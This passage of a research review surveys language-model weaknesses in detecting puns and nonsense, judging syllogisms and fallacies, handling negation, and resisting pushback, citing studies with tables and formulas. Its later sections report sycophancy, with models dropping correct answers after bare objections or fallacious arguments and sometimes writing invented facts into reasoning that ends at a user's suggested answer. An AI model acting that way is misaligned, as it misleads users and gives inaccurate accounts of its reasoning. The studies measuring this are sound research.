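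The models rarely made this mistake with unrelated sentences, so the structure of the altered ones must have contributed to it. Many English puns follow templates such as "Old bankers never die, they just…". In the standard test set that Zangari and Marcuzzo used, 171 of the 173 sentences with one of six such templates were puns, so a model could score well by recognizing the template. They therefore collected 600 puns and 600 ordinary sentences that all used the templates, including "I used to be a comedian, but my life became chaotic." When GPT-4o labeled a sentence a pun, it was right 98% of the time on the standard set and 80% on the new one. For DeepSeek-R1, the figure fell from 85% to 70%.

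When the prompt required GPT-4o to name the two words behind each pun, it rejected 58% of the random-word sentences, up from 26% with a simpler prompt, though it also missed slightly more real puns. It gave its verdict before naming the words, so it could not have used them as intermediate steps. The improvement must have come from the instructions and from worked examples that named both words. The simpler prompt evidently did not bring out all of the model's ability to reject false puns.

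Newer models still often report wordplay where there is none, at least in translation. In *Puns Lost in Translation*, Ermakova, Kuzmin and Kamps (2026) gave two reasoning models, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, English puns with French translations and asked whether the French contained wordplay. Translating a pun word for word usually destroys it, because the French word rarely has the same two meanings. Human annotators found wordplay in 44% of the translations, GPT-5.1 in 64% and Gemini in 83%. GPT-5.1 wrongly reported wordplay in about 45% of the translations without it, and Gemini in 75%. Both models missed at most about a tenth of the translations that did contain wordplay.

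Ermakova and colleagues suggest two causes. The models may treat a pun in the English as carrying over into the French, or they may be agreeing with what the questioner seems to expect, a tendency known as sycophancy. Mistral similarly found irony in sincere remarks once a prompt had raised the possibility.

### Spelling, sound and tokens

Tokenization is another possible cause, because it hides spelling and sound. A model might receive "dragon" as one number and "drag on" as two others, and the numbers don't show that the two sound alike. The model has to learn such facts indirectly, from rhymes, misspellings and jokes.

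Models do learn something about how words sound. Liao and Shi (2026), in *How Tokenization Limits Phonological Knowledge Representation in Language Models*, trained linear probes on the internal vectors of several small models to tell whether two words rhyme. They left out pairs with the same last three letters so that spelling would not reveal the answer. The best probe on Llama 3.1 8B was right 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the researchers put slashes between the letters, which forced the model to read them one by one, accuracy rose to 85%. For GPT-2, a much older and smaller model, it rose from 66% to 79%.

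ByT5, a transformer that processes text as bytes (roughly one per letter in English), reached 81% with only 580 million weights. A transformer can therefore work without word-piece tokens or changes to its attention layers, so any limit caused by tokenization comes from the input format.

Liao and Shi also measured how badly tokens match syllables. "Musical" has the syllables mu-si-cal, but a tokenizer might cut it into "mus" and "ical". The two divisions disagree at three of the six gaps between letters, so the mismatch is $3/6 = 0.5$. Probes predicted the number of syllables much better for words with no mismatch than for words with a mismatch above 0.25. But a word with no mismatch has exactly as many tokens as syllables, so a probe could get the answer by counting tokens, without any information about sound. This makes the result weaker evidence than it looks.

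A model doesn't always use the information in its vectors when it answers. When Liao and Shi asked the models directly whether words rhyme, adding slashes did not reliably help, but further training did. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on 1,200 pronunciation exercises, mixed with ordinary conversations, so that it wrote out how words sound before answering. It improved at rhymes, syllables and pronunciation with its tokenizer unchanged, and lost about one percentage point on general tests.

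In *PunGraph*, Su, Huang and colleagues (2026) connected sound to puns more directly. They gave models a pun, pointed out the written pun word, and asked for the word it stood for, such as "sale" for "sail". Many of Qwen2.5-7B's wrong guesses sounded little like the pun word. The researchers then used a pronunciation dictionary to list similar-sounding candidates and let the model choose. Qwen2.5-7B's score rose from 37 to 59 and Llama 4 Maverick's from 74 to 83, on a scale where 100 is perfect and both missed and wrong answers lower the score. Neither is a reasoning model. GPT-4o scored 79 without the dictionary.

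These gains probably overstate the benefit. As Su and colleagues describe the method, only answers already known to be wrong got a second attempt, so the score could hardly fall. Even with the dictionary, Qwen2.5-7B's most common error was choosing the wrong candidate from the list. The list lacked the right word in only 19% of the remaining failures.

Some puns don't depend on similar sounds, so a model's lack of information about sound can't explain its errors on them. In "Old bankers never die, they just lose interest", both readings use the same word, "interest". On puns of this kind, GPT-4o gave at least one of the two meanings in 98.5% of cases but both in only 76.3%. Part of the gap may come from the automatic scoring, which compared the model's definitions with reference ones and could reject a correct definition that was worded unusually.

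Human checks of the altered puns also suggest that sound is only part of the problem. Five native English speakers examined 80 sentences that GPT-4o had wrongly accepted as puns. In 66, the context didn't support one of the readings the model proposed. In 50, the two words weren't similar enough to make a pun, and many sentences had both faults. For DeepSeek-R1, the figures were 50 and 27. The judgments were partly subjective, with only moderate agreement in a trial round. Tokenization could plausibly cause the errors about similar words, but even perfect information about how "wyvern" sounds would not be enough for a model to detect that nothing in the sentence is shrivelling.

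### Nonsense with a point

In *Drivel-ology* (2025), Wang, Xiao and colleagues coined the word "Drivelology" for remarks that sound foolish but have a hidden meaning. One example is "I deeply admire Che Guevara's anti-capitalist spirit, so I bought all his merchandise." The reader has to know who Guevara was, notice that buying the merchandise contradicts the admiration, and recognize a joke about people who express their politics only by shopping.

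The team collected 600 such remarks from social media in six languages, nearly half in Mandarin, and 600 other texts, including proverbs and pure nonsense. Seven multilingual annotators sorted the remarks by technique, such as paradox or wordplay, and wrote explanations of their meaning. GPT-4.5 drafted wrong explanations, and people edited them to make them plausible. A reviewer trained in linguistics and psychology checked everything and removed ambiguous cases.

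Models had to tell the remarks from the other texts, name the techniques, explain the meaning, and choose the right explanation from five options. The three models in the table have no separate reasoning mode. In the detection, labelling and multiple-choice tasks, they were prompted to answer before giving any reasons, so they had no written steps to draw on.

| Task | GPT-4o-mini | Claude 3.5 Haiku | DeepSeek-V3 |
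|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting the remarks (accuracy) | 75.0% | 71.9% | 81.7% |
| Naming the techniques (0–100) | 49.5 | 52.0 | 55.3 |
| Explaining the meaning (1–5, rated by GPT-4.1) | 2.90 | 3.39 | 3.59 |
| Choosing an explanation, easy version (accuracy) | 81.9% | 83.2% | 86.8% |
| Choosing an explanation, hard version (accuracy) | 4.7% | 11.6% | 15.5% |

The hard version replaced one of the five explanations with "none of the above". Random guessing would score 20%, so models that scored below that must have been systematically choosing wrong answers. The most likely reason is that "none of the above" was usually correct and these models almost always preferred a plausible explanation. If so, the test shows that they rarely reject every option, which is different from not getting the joke. Qwen3's score rose from 6% with 4 billion weights to 27% with 8 billion and 46% with 14 billion,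 which is hard to reconcile with a fixed limit of the architecture.

The models' typical errors were confusing the remarks with empty nonsense, giving incoherent reasons and missing the implied point. The labels for techniques are less clear-cut. In one remark, Meng Po, who gives the dead a soup of forgetfulness in Chinese folklore, says, "Those who have forgotten their names, please follow me." DeepSeek-V3 pointed to the cultural reference, while Claude 3.5 Haiku pointed to the paradox of calling people who don't know their own names. Both answers are defensible, and human annotators disagreed in similar ways about the Guevara remark. The study gives no human scores, so it's unclear how far below people these models are.

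Wang and colleagues could not afford to test stronger models, such as GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1. Qwen3-8B's accuracy in detecting the remarks rose from 65% with English instructions to 79% with Mandarin instructions.

### Recognizing, explaining and producing

The same results show that a model can be better at one of these skills than another. Claude 3.5 Haiku explained the nonsense remarks better than GPT-4o-mini but was worse at detecting them. DeepSeek-R1 recognized nearly all of 128 puns that Zangari and Marcuzzo had newly collected or written, but on average it correctly named only 1.5 of the two words that make up each pun. A model can therefore correctly recognize a pun while misreading it.

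A model that can explain a joke may still be unable to write one. *ChatGPT is fun, but it is not funny!* (2023) found that ChatGPT could explain puns that fitted a familiar pattern but could not reliably produce original humour. Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4 to write deliberate nonsense. With examples in the prompt, only one of 20 attempts matched the requested topic, technique and sentence structure. That attempt was a complaint about a book so profound that the speaker spent all night failing to understand its cover. Without definitions of the techniques, GPT-4 wrote simple contradictions such as "He's an honest liar", which have the form of a paradox but no particular point.

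In the translation experiments, models were better at producing wordplay than at judging it. The best entry combined several AI agents with a search for words related in sound and meaning. Human annotators judged that 77% of its French translations kept both the sense and some wordplay, compared with 36% of literal machine translations. When asked whether translations were good, GPT-5.1 approved only 35% of those by professional translators, all of which the annotators had accepted, and 22% of the literal ones. With a different scoring method, it rated that entry's translations well above the professionals'.

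## Mistaking plausible or persuasive wording for a valid argument

An argument's validity depends only on its form, not on whether its conclusion is true. Language models, like people, often let the conclusion influence their judgment of validity. Models also sometimes abandon a correct answer when someone argues badly against it or merely objects.

### Believable and unbelievable syllogisms

A syllogism has two premises and a conclusion, which relate three categories using "all", "some", "no" or "some … not". A valid syllogism can have a false conclusion if a premise is false, and an invalid one can have a true conclusion by luck, so there are four combinations:

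| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | All daisies are flowers. All flowers are plants. So all daisies are plants. | All plants are flowers. All flowers are daisies. So all plants are daisies. |
| Invalid | All daisies are plants. All flowers are plants. So all daisies are flowers. | All daisies are plants. All flowers are plants. So all flowers are daisies. |

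The invalid argument that all daisies are flowers is tempting because its premises and conclusion are all true. Replacing "flowers" with "trees" exposes the flaw, because the premises stay true but the conclusion becomes "all daisies are trees", which is false. The argument that all plants are daisies is easy to reject even though it is valid, because its premises and conclusion are all false.

If believability influences a model's judgments, the model will do better when belief and logic point to the same answer than when they conflict. The content effect measures this advantage, averaged over valid and invalid arguments:

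$$CE = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(A_{\text{valid, believable}} - A_{\text{valid, unbelievable}}) + (A_{\text{invalid, unbelievable}} - A_{\text{invalid, believable}})\big]$$

$A$ is the model's accuracy on each kind of argument. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, told Qwen2.5-32B to reply with only "valid" or "invalid". Its accuracy was 100% on valid arguments with believable conclusions and 60.9% on valid ones with unbelievable conclusions. On invalid arguments, it was 98.0% when the conclusion was unbelievable and 67.5% when it was believable. The content effect is therefore:

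$$\frac{(1.000 - 0.609) + (0.980 - 0.675)}{2} = 0.348$$

A score of 0 means believability makes no difference on average, and a score of 1 means it determines every answer. A score of 0 doesn't prove that a model is good at logic, since a model that called every argument valid would also get 0.

### Ten models, with and without written reasoning

Bertolazzi and colleagues built 1,280 syllogisms from ten sets of terms, such as labradors, dogs and canines. The syllogisms covered all 64 possible pairs of premise types, and half had true conclusions. The table shows how ten open-weight models did on the 30% of syllogisms the researchers kept for testing. The last two columns show how often each model accepted valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions.

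| Model | Content effect, direct answer | Content effect, chain of thought | Valid but unbelievable accepted, direct | Valid but unbelievable accepted, chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.418 | 0.147 | 29% | 71% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.361 | 0.072 | 32% | 93% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.348 | 0.095 | 61% | 93% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.194 | 0.003 | 64% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.218 | 0.014 | 70% | 95% |
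| Qwen3-14B | 0.213 | 0.017 | 61% | 98% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.063 | 0.064 | 90% | 87% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.213 | 0.104 | 72% | 86% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.129 | −0.006 | 84% | 100% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.182 | 0.021 | 75% | 99% |

A chain of thought reduced the effect in nine of the ten models. In the paper's main results, the effect fell from 0.348 to 0.096 in Qwen2.5-32B and from 0.213 to 0.014 in Qwen3-14B. These figures differ slightly from the fuller results in the table. Qwen3-32B had the smallest initial effect, which did not change, although overall accuracy rose from 90.9% to 95.6%.

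Small differences between scores in the table mean little. The 384 test syllogisms fall into four groups of roughly a hundred, so a single changed answer moves the metric by about 0.005. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) describes a system that paired a small model with a symbolic prover for a competition on this problem. It also warns that small samples make such scores noisy.

Telling a model to reason doesn't guarantee that it will. With some rewordings of the instruction, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B answered most questions directly. Ariel and colleagues found the reverse problem, where models reasoned in writing after being told not to.

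### How believability gets into the judgment

To find the cause, Bertolazzi and colleagues examined the models' internal vectors. As in the simplest probe for rhetorical questions, they computed a validity direction at each layer by subtracting one average from another, in this case the average vector just before a model answered "invalid" from the average just before it answered "valid". They computed a plausibility direction the same way from a separate task, in which the models judged whether single statements such as "All evergreens are pines" were true.

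They then added or subtracted these directions while the models were working. Changing a vector along the validity direction in the late layers reversed nearly all of a model's answers about validity. Unlike a probe, this experiment shows that the direction can change the model's answers.

The validity and plausibility directions were similar. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. For Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-14B, the average similarity was between 0.53 and 0.64, although the paper's text gives the lower end as 0.48. The researchers also compared validity with two unrelated judgments, whether a request is harmless and whether one category includes another. Those similarities were between −0.17 and 0.13, so the overlap isn't simply because both tasks have two possible answers.

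This overlap explains how one direction can affect the other judgment. Suppose, as a simplification, that a model answers "valid" when its vector lies far enough along the validity direction, which has a length of 1 and is written $u$. Adding a plausibility vector $p$ moves the model's vector along $u$ by:

$$u \cdot p = \lVert p \rVert \cos\theta$$

If the cosine is 0.6, then 60% of the length of $p$ counts towards "valid", even though the argument's form hasn't changed. A believable conclusion could have the same effect. In the experiment, the plausibility direction reversed judgments of validity, and the validity direction reversed judgments of truth. This worked on more than 75% of answers in at least one layer in nine of the ten models, and on about half in Qwen3-4B.

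Models with more similar directions also tended to have larger content effects. When models wrote out a chain of thought, the vectors for "valid" and "invalid" formed tighter groups, farther from the boundary between them, but the directions did not become measurably less similar. The written steps may give the model stronger grounds for its answer, so that believability still influences the answer but changes it less often.

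The team also reduced the effect without any written reasoning. They subtracted the truth task's average vector from the validity task's and added 1.5 times the difference at a well-chosen layer. This lowered Qwen2.5-32B's content effect, its preference for believable conclusions, to 0.072. Accuracy rose only from 81.6% to 82.2%, whereas a chain of thought raised it to 94.6%.

Neither remedy changes the architecture or the weights, so the effect is not a structural failure in the strict sense. Bertolazzi and colleagues suspect that it comes from the training data. Most valid arguments in ordinary text also have true premises, so a model rarely sees a valid argument with a false conclusion. They have not tested this explanation.

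### Belief bias in people

People make the same mistake. In 1983, the psychologists Jonathan Evans, Julie Barston and Paul Pollard found that people often accept an invalid syllogism if its conclusion is believable, a tendency known as belief bias. According to Bertolazzi and colleagues, the most influential explanation is dual-process theory, in which people have a fast, intuitive way of thinking and a slower, analytical one. A model's direct answer and its chain of thought are only loosely analogous to these two modes.

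Humans also show belief bias, so finding it in transformers is not by itself evidence of a cause peculiar to transformers.

The resemblance doesn't prove a shared cause either. Models might have learned the bias from text written by biased people, or formed the association from sound arguments, as Bertolazzi and colleagues suspect. A better test of the architecture's role would be to train a different kind of network on the same text and see whether it shows the same bias. The resemblance also has limits, since *Label Over Logic?* (2026) reports that cues about an argument's source bias people's judgments of fallacies more than they bias models'.

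### False alarms about fallacies

Many everyday arguments are bad because of their content rather than their form. "Dr. Lind says the bridge is safe, so it probably is" is reasonable if Dr. Lind is a structural engineer, but if Dr. Lind is a dentist, it is an informal fallacy called an appeal to authority. Both arguments follow the same pattern, so a model that recognizes only the pattern can't tell them apart.

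In *Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection*, Singh, Pathak and Singh (2026) found that standard tests rarely check whether a model can tell a fallacy from a good argument that follows the same pattern. In a sample of 183 supposedly non-fallacious texts from four benchmarks, only 3 were good arguments that followed the pattern of a fallacy. Most of the others were arguments of a different kind, bare opinions or off-topic remarks.

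They therefore had Gemini 2.5 Flash write a sound counterpart to each fallacious comment, using the same pattern. Three human annotators accepted 67 of a sample of 72. The researchers then asked three models, without a chain of thought, to name the fallacy in each text or say there was none. The table shows how often the models wrongly reported a fallacy.

| Model | Benchmark's own non-fallacious texts | Sound arguments with a fallacy's pattern |
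|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.1% | 37.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53.9% | 66.6% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 32.5% | 33.0% |

All three models raised many false alarms even on the ordinary texts, so the pattern can't be the only cause. But it did affect which fallacy they named. The researchers also made arguments on the same topics that followed a different pattern, and the models gave these the original fallacy's name 25 to 46 percentage points less often than they gave it to the sound counterparts.

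But when the models only had to decide whether an argument was fallacious, without naming the type, all three flagged the sound counterparts less often than the ordinary texts, by 8 to 33 percentage points. Asking a model to choose from a list of fallacies evidently encourages it to match patterns, much as GPT-4o accepted false puns that followed a familiar template. The percentages obtained with such a list therefore aren't general false-alarm rates.

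The experiment also doesn't show whether written reasoning would help, though such reasoning doesn't prevent every mistake of this kind. In an example from *ArgBench* (2026), Llama-3.3-70B reasoned step by step about an appeal to emotion but called it a false dilemma, a fallacy that wrongly limits the choice to two options. The argument happened to present two extreme options, and the model focused on those.

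### Giving in to a bad argument

A model that can identify fallacies may still be persuaded by them. In the 2023 LOGICOM debates, one model tried to persuade a second, sometimes with fallacies, while a third moderated. The second model often changed its position. But the debates were about questions with no agreed answer, such as whether the school day should be longer, so changing position was not necessarily an error.

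Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Truth or Sophistry?*, used 1,952 questions with known answers. If a model answered correctly, they first showed it a false claim with no argument. If it didn't accept the claim, they gave it up to three fallacious arguments and asked the question again after each. Resistance is the share of cases in which the model never switched to a wrong answer.

Average resistance rose with size in the Llama 3.1 family, from about 60% for the model with 8 billion weights to 77% for the one with 405 billion. It was about 84% for GPT-4 and 89% for DeepSeek-V3. Llama 3.1 405B's resistance to equivocation, a fallacy that shifts between two meanings of a word, was only 29%.

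Asking GPT-4 for a chain of thought on one set of questions raised its resistance to most fallacies by 7 to 13 points, but its resistance to appeals to authority, already only 39%, fell by 2 points. The models tested are now old. The arguments also included invented facts, so a model may have failed to resist an argument because it accepted those facts, not because it missed the flaw in the reasoning.

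In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) tested newer models with their reasoning modes off. Each model wrote arguments for wrong options in multiple-choice questions. In a new session, the model answered a question, and the researchers then showed it one of these arguments. They introduced the argument only as reasoning that supported another choice and did not tell the model that its answer was wrong.

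Llama 3.1 8B abandoned 97.3% of its correct answers, the largest share of any model. GPT-5.1 abandoned 23.4%, and Qwen3.5-35B abandoned the smallest share, 17.5%. Within the Qwen3.5 family, the rate fell from 64.3% at 4 billion weights to 39.3% at 9 billion and 17.5% at 35 billion. Size isn't the only factor, though, since Llama 3.3 70B abandoned 75.8%.

The length of the argument made little difference on average. One-sentence arguments changed 48.4% of answers and ten-sentence arguments changed 50.2%. The subject mattered more, with the models changing 20.9% of their correct answers in elementary mathematics and 80.8% in moral disputes. A model can often check an answer in mathematics, but even a careful reader may find the opposing argument in a moral dispute reasonable.

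A model's ability to write a bad argument is also different from its ability to resist one. Llama 3.1 8B refused to write 41% of the wrong arguments it was asked for but accepted nearly all those it received. GPT-5.1 almost never refused, and its arguments were among the most persuasive to other models.

### Giving in to a bare objection

Models can also change an answer when the user offers no argument. In *Reasoning Models Are More Easily Gaslighted Than You Think*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested three reasoning models on questions about images, including charts and geometry problems. Whenever a model answered correctly, they replied with a denial such as "No, that's incorrect. Please verify your answer."

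Average accuracy fell from 73.2% to 47.6% for o4-mini, from 67.8% to 41.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and from 69.3% to 40.5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers challenged only correct answers, so accuracy could not rise, and the models lost between 35% and 42% of their correct answers. The paper also reports a drop of more than 53 points on a special test, but the researchers chose its questions partly because the models had changed their answers to them.

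A model might change some answers if it simply answered again. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) accounted for this in tests of eleven recent models by replaying each conversation with and without the user's objection and counting only the difference. Nine models ran without visible reasoning. Of the other two, Gemini 3.1 Pro used brief hidden reasoning, and GPT-6 Astra's reasoning cannot be turned off.

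On 240 moral questions, the models that changed their answers most when the user stated the opposite opinion were not those that changed them most when the user only expressed doubt. GPT-5 mini changed its answer 38.1 percentage points more often after an opposing opinion but only 4.7 points more often after mild doubt. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the figures were 13.1 and 21.7 points. Claude Opus 5 hardly changed its answers in either case. The models' rankings in the two cases were almost uncorrelated, so a single "sycophancy" score can be misleading.

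Pushback does more harm than good if a model can't tell when it is wrong. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) found that a Qwen and a Llama model dropped 41.8% and 43.1% of their correct answers under pushback but corrected only 12.5% and 14.0% of their wrong ones. The comparison is slightly unfair because a model that drops a wrong answer may choose another wrong one. The study found no single internal direction that it could use to control whether the models give in to pushback, though such directions exist for validity and plausibility.

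### Deference before and after training

A model changes its answer only when the user's influence outweighs the model's confidence. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, measured these separately on multiple-choice questions. They defined a model's lead as:

$$\text{lead} = \ln p(\text{own answer}) - \ln p(\text{suggested answer})$$

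Suppose a model gives its own answer a probability of 80% and the user's suggested answer 10%. The model's answer leads by $\ln(80/10) \approx 2.1$. If the user's suggestion changes the probabilities to 50% and 40%, the lead shrinks to $\ln(50/40) \approx 0.2$. The suggestion has an influence of about 1.9, but the answer stays the same. If the probabilities had started at 60% and 30%, the lead would have been only 0.7, and the same influence would have changed the answer. A user's claim can therefore influence two models equally and still change their answers at different rates.

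The researchers applied this measure to 13 versions of models with 7 or 8 billion weights. Some were base models, trained only to predict text, and others had also been trained further. For claims in the question itself, the researchers read the probabilities from a single forward pass, so the models could not reason in writing first.

Every base model was influenced more by a claim from a professor than by one from an unreliable source, possibly because experts are usually right in the text it was trained on. The tendency to give in after an objection such as "Are you sure? I don't think that's right" came mostly from later training. Base models mostly kept their answers, but every version with later training dropped them more often. When the objection named another answer, most of the trained versions gave up firmly held answers about as often as loosely held ones, which looks more like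 obedience than weighing evidence.

The base models and the models trained from them have the same architecture, so the transformer alone can't explain the difference. But studies disagree about where it starts. Yao and colleagues cite one in which smaller base models abandoned about half their answers when challenged.

### What written reasoning can override

*Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared models' direct answers with their chain-of-thought answers on questions that included a hint, either the user's own guess or a suggestion from "a Stanford professor". The table shows how often the models adopted a wrong hint on questions they had answered correctly without one.

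| Model | User's guess, direct | User's guess, chain of thought | Professor, direct | Professor, chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.3% | 8.2% | 83.9% | 20.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.5% | 25.1% | 50.7% | 18.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 21.9% | 14.5% | 50.4% | 23.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 32.1% | 23.9% | 77.3% | 44.2% |
| o3-mini | 5.5% | 1.3% | 21.8% | 11.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.1% | 17.2% | 16.0% | 25.1% |

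Written reasoning helped five of the six models resist the suggested answer, often a great deal, but made Claude 3.5 Sonnet more likely to give in. The "direct" results for o3-mini still involve reasoning, since it is a reasoning model and the researchers only told it not to explain its answer. When models gave in after reasoning, their chains of thought sometimes contained calculation errors, invented facts or contradictions that led to the suggested answer.

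Whether a model shows its working after an objection can also affect its answer. Huang and Zhang gave six models arithmetic problems that involved tracking two changing numbers over many rounds. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed its working in 15% of replies when nobody objected, but in 70% to 91% after most kinds of polite objection. Of the replies with working after an objection, 85% to 94% ended with the right answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 often changed its answer without showing any working, and when the user stated the opposite opinion, it abandoned correct answers more readily than wrong ones. Both models had their reasoning modes off but could still show their working in the reply.

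A model may also be less likely to give up a wrong answer when the answer includes a calculation. The researchers replaced some of Sonnet 4.6's earlier answers with full calculations that contained an error. When a user expressed doubt, the model abandoned these answers less often than wrong answers without any working. It still corrected the faulty calculations in 38% to 57% of cases, depending on the objection, and abandoned correct ones in only 4% to 6%.

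The content effect in syllogisms is therefore the clearest case of a learned association that written reasoning can override. The premises contain everything the model needs, and a few steps are usually enough to check the conclusion. The tendency to give in to other people's claims is more persistent, as the reasoning models' results on image questions show. The objection remains in the text the model reads, and the model can write reasons to accept or reject it. But transformers differ greatly in how often they give in, and further training changes the same model's behavior, so this tendency doesn't look structural in the strict sense either.

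Training a model never to back down would not solve the problem. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) distinguishes giving up a correct answer without new information from correcting a wrong one after receiving evidence, and warns that training a model not to do the first can make it worse at the second.

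## Negation and other logical words

Language models can overlook a word like "not" when a question brings up a familiar answer, just as they can overlook an argument's form when its conclusion is believable. For example, they often answer "Madrid" to the question "What is not the capital of Spain?", even though Paris, Lisbon or almost anything else would be correct.

### Why "not" doesn't add up

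A model's probabilities for the next token come from scores, which the words in the prompt can raise or lower. In "The Colosseum is in the country of", "Colosseum" raises the scores of words connected with Rome, and "country" raises the scores of country names. Both raise the score of "Italy", which ends up highest. *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) points out that "not" doesn't fit this pattern. It can go with any concept, so it doesn't favour any answer by itself.

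A small calculation shows the problem. Suppose a model can answer only "frog" or "dog", and each word in the prompt adds a fixed amount to the lead of "frog" over "dog". "An animal that is an amphibian" has to produce a positive lead, $a$, and "an animal that is a mammal" a negative one, $m$. Inserting "not" adds some amount $n$, which should reverse both results:

$$a > 0, \qquad m < 0, \qquad a + n < 0, \qquad m + n > 0$$

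The third condition requires $n$ to be negative and the fourth requires it to be positive, so no fixed contribution satisfies both. The model has to combine "not" with "amphibian" before it adds up the scores. With several "not"s in a row, the answer depends on whether there is an odd or even number of them.

Transformers can combine words in this way. Attention can carry information about "not" to the position of "amphibian", where the layer's small network can combine the two into a new representation. But the model must learn to do this, and simple associations, such as the one between "amphibian" and "frog", also affect the scores.

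### How often models repeat the original answer

In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) inserted "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means" into questions from six benchmarks about facts, fictional worlds and pictures. They tested eight models on half of the resulting 105,048 examples. They asked each model the original and the negated question separately, and counted only cases where it had answered the original correctly.

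| Model | Changed its answer under negation |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 39.1% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 46.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 47.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 48.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 52.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 60.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62.6% |

The models therefore repeated the original answer in 37% to 71% of cases. When they changed it, the new answer was nearly always of the right kind, such as another city.

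Yoon and colleagues do not report whether GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 could reason in writing before they answered, so their figures can't show how either model performs specifically with or without such reasoning.

The questions are also odd. The researchers used GPT-5.6 Luna to screen them for grammar and clear meaning, but told it not to reject a question for being unusual in conversation. Someone asked "What is by no means the capital of India?" might well assume a mistake and reply "New Delhi", which would count as a failure here. This probably inflates the failure rate, but we don't know by how much because the questions weren't tested on people. Oddness is unlikely to explain all the failures, because Zhou and colleagues found similar ones with prompts as ordinary as "Here is a list of animals that are not amphibians:".

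### From "not" to "Paris"

To find out how "not" leads a model to choose another city, Yoon and colleagues examined cases in which Gemma 3 12B succeeded. They ran the model on both versions of a question, replaced part of the attention output in one run with the same part from the other, and measured how far the model's preference moved back towards "Madrid".

Information about "not" first moves to the words "the capital of", mostly in layers 8 to 11. In layers 22 to 25, it moves from those words to the last position, where the answer forms. The direct route from "not" to the last position has almost no effect.

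The word "not" changes the model's vector at the last position in nearly the same direction whatever the question is about. When the researchers subtracted the average change at one layer, Gemma 3 12B returned to its original answer in 41.8% of cases, compared with 4.6% when they left the vector alone. The subtraction had a smaller effect in Qwen3.5-9B, where the rate rose from 1.1% to 11.6%, and almost none in Llama 3.1 8B at the layer they compared, so this part of the explanation may not hold equally for every model.

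The later layers respond in three ways. Each layer runs several attention calculations, called heads, side by side. Some heads that normally draw on "Spain" to retrieve "Madrid" now give that word less weight. In one head, the weight on such words fell from 36.3% to 8.6%. Other heads give more weight to "capital", which keeps the answer a city. Finally, individual units in the small networks raise the score of a favoured alternative, such as "Paris".

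The model's favourite answer stays much the same whatever the original answer was. If the favourite is Paris, promoting it works for "What is not the capital of Spain?" but fails for "What is not the capital of France?", where Paris is the one answer to avoid. Gemma 3 12B changed its answer in 53.2% of cases when its favourite differed from the original answer, but in only 34.2% when the two were the same.

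Models also repeated an answer more often when they had been more confident of it, although the strength of this link varied between models. This is surprising, because the surer someone is that Madrid is the capital, the easier it should be to avoid saying so. A possible explanation is that "not" only lowers the score of "Madrid", which still scores highest if its lead was large enough, just as a model can keep a confident answer despite a user's wrong suggestion.

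The failures partly fit this explanation. In failed cases, the head that draws on "Spain" still reduced its weight, but only from 38.1% to 17.2%. Doubling the changes in the selected network units eliminated about 41% of the repeated answers. However, there was no sign in any of four models that the heads that retrieve the original answer supported it more strongly in failed cases. The cause of the link with confidence is therefore still unknown.

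Training can strengthen the correction. Yoon and colleagues trained Gemma 3 12B to make a larger adjustment when its original answer was more confident, using one of the six benchmarks. It then changed its answer in 96.6% of test cases from that benchmark, up from 58.1%, and in 85.0% on the other five, up from 46.9%. Its average on general tests fell by less than half a point. (A breakdown by favoured answer in the same paper gives rates of only 67.1% and 40.2% after training, which is hard to square with the overall figures.)

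### Shortcuts in the late layers

Zhou and colleagues tested six base models, each with about 7 billion weights, on 648 prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". Each prompt had one right and one wrong candidate answer, and the researchers read the scores each model gave the two candidates as the next token. The models could not write out any steps first.

The table gives their accuracy on positive and negated prompts. "Responds" is the share of pairs in which inserting "not" moved the scores in the right direction, whether or not the right answer scored highest. The last column shows accuracy on negated prompts after the researchers disabled attention in the later layers.

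| Model | Positive | Negated | Responds to "not" | Negated, late attention off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 95.2% | 50.5% | 97.4% | 67.8% |
| Qwen2.5 | 93.5% | 57.6% | 96.0% | 65.4% |
| Qwen3 | 91.8% | 55.7% | 95.2% | 64.2% |
| Gemma 2 | 96.5% | 49.7% | 97.5% | 66.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 96.3% | 45.2% | 95.1% | 65.9% |
| OLMo 2 | 96.3% | 54.0% | 97.8% | 68.7% |

A model can respond to "not" and still be wrong. If "frog" leads "dog" by 5 points on the positive prompt and by 1 point on the negated one, the scores have moved in the right direction, but "frog" still scores higher. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the models process negation correctly internally, but that attention heads in late layers then override the result by promoting words that usually go with "amphibian".

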